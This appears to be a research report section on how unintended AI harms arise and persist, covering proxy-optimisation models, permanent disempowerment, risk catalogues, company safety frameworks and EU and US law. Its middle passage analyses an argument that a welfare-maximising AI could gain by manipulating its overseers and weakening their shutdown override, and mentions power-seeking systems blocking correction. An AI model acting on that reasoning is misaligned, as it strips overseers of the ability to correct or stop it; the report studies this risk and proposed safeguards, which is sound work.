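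Neth finds this condition too weak in one respect and too strong in another. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, the condition holds, but the robot raises the total from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't fall below zero. The theorem describes what would happen if the floor were low enough but doesn't show that it is. The condition also rules out any scale of value that has a worst possible level, although a bad proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

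Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. The example meets this requirement when both attributes start at 3, since a world without beauty can't be worth more than 4.25. It does not meet it when both start at 2. Where Actual Balance holds, pursuing the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than they were at the start, but the result doesn't show how soon this happens.

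Regular updating can prevent the decline. When happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, the resources that produce a little happiness would produce about four times as much beauty. If the designers switch the proxy to beauty at that point, and stop the robot when the two attributes are equal, the total climbs to 6.64, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating guarantees an improvement under several conditions:

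- The robot wastes nothing, and reduces a missing attribute only to increase one that counts.
- It changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy.
- People know which attributes currently matter most for the resources they use.
- The robot does not interfere with the updates.

Only the last of these involves resistance to correction. A perfectly obedient robot can still do harm if it works too fast or if nobody can tell what is getting worse. In the model, if the robot might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

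Neth doubts that people can meet the condition about knowledge, because if they could measure everything they valued, they would have little need for a proxy. Stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse is less demanding, but it can still be difficult because the effects may be delayed or have some other cause.

The model supports the sceptic's belief that correction works, but it may make correction look easier than it is. In the example, resources flow back from happiness to beauty as easily as they flowed out, so a late update repairs everything. In reality, an extinct species or a forgotten skill may not come back. The model therefore explains how unintended harm can build up, but not whether it would be permanent.

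### What permanence requires

Sienicki and Sienicki try to specify what an argument for permanent harm must prove. They distinguish human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over the future. For disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have lost every realistic way of regaining that influence. Neither heavy reliance on AI nor a failure to recover by a particular date establishes this.

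They divide the probability of a permanent loss into two parts:

probability of permanent loss = *c*(1 − *q*) + *g*

Here *c* is the probability of an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *q* is the probability of avoiding permanent loss if that catastrophe happens, and *g* is the probability of permanent loss without one. They give no estimates for these probabilities. If *c* were 10%, *q* were 95% and *g* were 1%, the total would be 1.5%, and two-thirds of it would come from gradual change. But *g* is the hardest of the three to estimate, because a slow loss of influence that people can still reverse looks much like one they can't.

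By this standard, Clarke's first three mechanisms are incomplete. They explain why one generation might fail to correct a harmful system, but not why every later generation would fail too. Irreversible physical damage could prevent correction permanently. So could a loss of skills, but only if no country or community kept the ability to build an alternative. Owners could block correction for as long as they and their successors held power. A capable AI system that sought power might need none of these special circumstances, because it could block correction indefinitely. Christiano's view that power-seeking is the main route to permanence is therefore reasonable, but the sceptic's stronger claim, that it is the only route, doesn't follow.

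Permanent harm can also be much less severe than the worst case. Clarke lists locked-in worlds in which people slowly die out, or live long, healthy lives in addictive virtual realities without freedom or understanding. But he also includes worlds better than today's, in which people live well but fail to use most of the resources they could have had. This last outcome would be an existential catastrophe only by a very demanding standard of what humanity could have achieved.

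### A good goal and a weaker veto

The sceptical argument usually assumes that a system resists correction because it has the wrong goal. In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Clark (2026) argues that a system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could also have a reason to weaken people's power to override it. Killing everybody would defeat that goal, but the system could make sure that the people in charge never use the off switch without making the population worse off.

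The override can set back the system's goal because the people who hold the override sometimes act for reasons unrelated to human welfare, such as legal liability or political pressure. If *v* is the chance that they intervene and *L* is the share of the goal that an intervention would destroy, the expected loss is *vL*. With *v* at 1% and *L* at 10%, the expected loss is 0.1% of the goal.

Suppose 1,000 overseers hold the override for a population of 8 billion. Even if manipulating the overseers destroyed all their welfare, the population's total would fall by only about 0.00001%. A system that added up everybody's welfare would gain about 8,000 times as much as it lost, before counting its effort and the risk of getting caught. The harm to the overseers would cancel out the gain only if about 8 million people held the override.

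Clark's conclusion applies only to a system that sees no value in correction. A system that is unsure of its goal, or expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, has a reason to keep the override working. The argument also fails if the goal forbids violating people's autonomy, or counts unaccountable rule as a loss to everyone who lives under it. The incentive also shrinks as the system succeeds in weakening oversight, because once overseers hardly ever intervene, reducing their power further gains the system little and may not be worth the effort. Clark describes an incentive and does not predict that any existing system will act on it.

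The system in this argument resists correction, so the argument doesn't show that harm can become permanent without resistance. It shows that a benevolent goal may not be enough to prevent resistance, so designers may have to protect human control as an aim in its own right. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests one way to do this, with an AI whose objective measures how much power people have. Designers could also include in the AI's model of the world a chance that it will break down or become corrupted. Plans that left people helpless without the AI would then score badly, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it or trying to weaken the override.

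*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people and AI systems as bargaining with each other, and assumes that AI gains bargaining power as it becomes more capable and less dependent on people. In that model, people who wait to build a binding safeguard have to negotiate it from a weaker position. The paper therefore recommends tracking both how capable AI has become and how much of the labour, chips and electricity it needs still depends on people.

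## How do risk lists, company safety rules and laws treat unintended harm?

People are more likely to correct an unintended harm if a list, test or law prompts someone to look for it. Catalogues of AI risk include many harms that nobody intends, but AI companies' safety frameworks mostly omit them. Some laws depend on what a company intended, others on what it could have foreseen or what its product did.

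### Counting risks by intent

One of the largest catalogues of AI risks is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and coded most of them by cause. They call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. Each kind makes up 35% of the coded risks, and the original frameworks left the intent unclear in most of the rest. AI systems cause 42% of the risks and people cause 38%. The rest come from interaction between the two or have no clear cause.

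These codes record what somebody expected, which differs from what they aimed at. If the company behind the video app doesn't know that alarming clips make its users anxious, the anxiety counts as an unintentional harm. If its researchers discover the effect and the company carries on, the anxiety becomes an expected outcome and counts as intentional, although the company still wants only more viewing time and the ranker still does no planning. This is close to what Ashton calls oblique intent. The intent code also doesn't record whose goal it was, so the 35% is not the share of risks that come from goal-directed AI systems.

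The shares measure how often writers mention a risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the database doesn't capture how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact. An earlier edition with 1,612 risks, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, breaks the list down by subject:

| Subject | Share of risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 7% | 48% |
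| Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 32% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 33% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |

Competition therefore gets much less attention than misaligned goals, even though it drives most of the scenarios in which obedient AI systems do harm. The catalogue also has no category for gradual disempowerment, though it covers parts of the problem under loss of agency, concentration of power, inequality, the devaluation of human work and competitive dynamics. But Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that a loss in one of these areas leads to losses in the others, which a list of separate risks can't show.

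### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms with a series of questions about the people who made the technology. Was a single group mainly accountable for it? Did that group expect a major impact on society? Did it expect a substantial risk? Did it intend harm? The answers lead to six types:

| Type | What the creators expected or wanted | Example |
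|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is accountable | Trading programs from many firms crash the stock market |
| 2. Bigger than expected | No major impact | A free advice chatbot becomes hugely popular |
| 3. Worse than expected | A major impact, but no substantial risk | An email assistant teaches people to distrust each other |
| 4. Wilful indifference | Harm, as a side effect of profit or influence | A company ignores signs that its product hurts users |
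| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Harm | Terrorists build a weapon |
| 6. State weaponisation | Harm, on behalf of a government | An army uses AI in a civil war |

The first four types involve no intent to harm. The stock market example really happened, in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage.

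Most of the other examples are short stories. In one, a six-month trial of an advice chatbot finds that users benefit and almost never regret using it. After the release, more than half of people in their twenties use the chatbot, and friends discover that it has told them all to distance themselves from whatever is causing them stress. Leaving a job or a degree now seems normal, and many of them do it together. The trial missed this because it didn't include whole groups of friends, much as experiments on individual feeds miss changes across a whole platform.

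The email assistant suggests replies and privately explains each one. Users accept more suggestions when the explanation makes them nervous, for instance by warning that a friend might take offence. The assistant learns to give more such warnings, and people gradually become more secretive and easier to offend. Its makers counted how often people used the product, and later wish they had also asked users how they felt about their email.

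Critch and Russell's questions are useful for deciding who should have acted. Facebook's 2018 change of metric arguably began as type 3 and moved towards type 4 once the company's researchers had reported the problem. But the questions are about what the creators expected, not how the system works. An email assistant that planned to make its users anxious would be type 3, and so would one that repeated whatever had worked. The two might need different remedies, because the first could look for ways around a correction.

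### What experts expect by 2030

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, has a separate category of "systemic risks" that covers effects on jobs and human autonomy. Its evidence on autonomy includes early signs that relying on AI weakens critical thinking and that a small share of AI companion users become lonelier. The report discusses manipulation mainly under malicious use, where someone intends harm, so a chatbot that learns to flatter because users like it is harder to classify.

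Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to compare the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT catalogue. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds they saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards, then assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective ones.

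These are the average probabilities of a catastrophe within five years:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thus considered competition and concentrated power about as dangerous as AI systems with goals of their own. The differences among these three are too small to rank them, because the 95% interval for competitive dynamics alone runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. The ratings also came from different groups of experts, since experts assessed only the risks they knew about.

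The survey is weaker evidence on whether unintended harm can be catastrophic by itself. It defined "competitive dynamics" as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so an expert could rate that risk highly while expecting a power-seeking system to do the damage. The "dangerous capabilities" category also combined misuse, misaligned goals and accidents.

The threshold for "catastrophic" was also fairly low. More than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy would each qualify, even if it wasn't permanent. Because the categories overlap, their probabilities cannot be added together.

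Slow harms were also at a disadvantage. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find it easier to picture a severe attack than a severe but gradual social change, and the five-year limit excludes most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24 when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth by estimated severity. Some of that gap may reflect harm that the severity scale didn't capture, though the experts also chose risks outside their own field when choosing their top three.

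Safeguards reduced the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half and that for concentration of power by less than 40%. One expert thought power would be hard to disperse because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the study, suggests competition policy and labour protections for such problems because guardrails on AI models may not be enough.

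### What triggers action at AI companies

The experts nevertheless gave much of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments and regulators. The largest developers have written frameworks that specify which model abilities require stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The last criterion makes it hard to include slow harms. A gradual loss of skills or influence would qualify only if people had no feasible way to repair it, and Clarke and his critics disagree about whether they would.

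OpenAI included persuasion among the tracked areas in its first framework, in 2023, but dropped it from the 2025 version. It said it would deal with persuasion through rules on how people may use its products, such as limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would be likely to cause severe harm. The framework classes this as misuse, so it focuses mainly on people who exploit the model.

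In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but set no threshold, because it thought this ability was not yet well enough understood. Its February 2026 rewrite focuses on weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

All these thresholds concern what a particular model can do. They would not detect a harm that appears only when millions of people rely on similar models, or when several sellers' models set prices in the same market. Companies can study some of these effects, as Sharma and colleagues did for Claude, but that study was not a test that a model had to pass before release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases over a model's behaviour. This comes closer to covering unintended influence, but it still concerns one model at a time.

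European rules fill part of the gap. All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. It requires developers to always assess harmful manipulation and three other risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

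The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend the manipulation, while "effect" suggests that intent isn't required. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) discussed a draft with very similar wording and interpreted "purposefully" using Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent. That interpretation would exclude manipulation that happens by chance and could also exclude the ordinary ranker.

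The ban is broader under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025. A system can fall under it even if its provider never meant it to manipulate anybody, for example if it picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or learned to exploit human feedback. That would cover chatbots like the ones Williams and colleagues trained, if real users suffered significant harm. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which ultimately decide what the Act means.

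The Act's preamble adds that a provider need not have intended the harm. It makes an exception for distortions that come from outside the system and the provider could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled. On the Commission's reading, then, liability depends mainly on the system's effect, with some protection for companies that could not have foreseen it.

Even so, much unintended influence would escape the ban. Franklin and colleagues object that it protects behaviour but not preferences. A feed could change what people want now and lead to harmful decisions only years later, when they would be hard to trace back to it. They propose extending the ban to systems that purposefully distort preferences, but "purposefully" would raise the same question about intent.

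Krook sees a similar problem with chatbots used for therapy. The Act counts harm that accumulates over time, but a chatbot might reinforce somebody's low mood over months of conversations, none of which seems important by itself. Telling users they are talking to a machine may not help, since people become attached to chatbots even when they know this, and some evidence suggests that telling them increases their trust.

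Proof is also difficult, because a regulator has to show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. The experiments on feeds found small average effects among thousands of users, which is poor evidence about any one person's decision.

### Duties to look for systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year how their design, including their algorithms, might harm society. The assessment must cover "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on elections, public debate, children and people's mental well-being, among other things. Platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they don't.

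This duty depends on whether harm is foreseeable. Nobody has to prove that a platform wanted to harm its users or changed a particular person's decision. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law through addictive design, including endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommendations. It argued that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users.

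Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a company to consider its cumulative effect on society. But it depends on good measurement, and the platforms carry out the first assessment themselves. A platform that ran experiments only on individual users could miss its effect on what political parties post.

Critch and Russell go further and want an institution that can monitor interactions among many companies' algorithms, since there might be harmful patterns that no single company causes or could notice. It would also check whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated part of the economy. As a start, they suggest that companies report their use of computing power much as they already report their use of money or controlled substances.

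### Pricing software and the need for an agreement

Competition law has the largest gap for unintended harm. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on price-fixing, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A seller does not break it merely by charging high prices or by sensibly predicting what its rivals will do. If two pricing programs learn separately to keep prices high, as Calvano's did, there may be no agreement for a court to find.

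In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that competing landlords had given RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that the software used it to help them align their prices. The case was easier to bring because the landlords had a common supplier, so the government could describe their contracts and shared data as an agreement, regardless of what the algorithm itself was doing.

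In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The company would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. These terms cover the exchange of information, so they would not affect independent programs that track each other's public prices, like those that German petrol stations may have used.

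Sharing a supplier is not always enough for liability either. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not themselves restrain competition between the hotels. Liability under section 1 therefore requires an agreement, and then depends on the agreement's purpose or effect. A seller that joined an agreement that harmed competition can be liable even if it never intended to collude. If its software raises prices without any agreement, it is usually not liable.

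### Lawsuits over addictive design

American families, school districts and states have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap over features that they say make young people use the platforms compulsively. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs focus on the products' design and the companies' failure to warn people about it.

Many of these claims rest on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. The plaintiffs do not have to show that anyone wanted children to become addicted, or that the algorithm planned it. Internal research can be very important evidence because it shows what a company knew. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in one of the first of these cases to reach trial, brought by a young woman over harm to her mental health.

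Such cases still need an injured person and evidence that the product contributed to the injury. A British coroner made such a finding about the death of a teenager who had seen a great deal of recommended material on self-harm. Krook describes the finding as the first in the world, although an inquest establishes how somebody died, not who is liable. Negligence law is much less suited to harms spread thinly over a whole population. A Polish voter could hardly sue Facebook because a party's posts had become more negative, even if this left every voter in the country slightly worse off.
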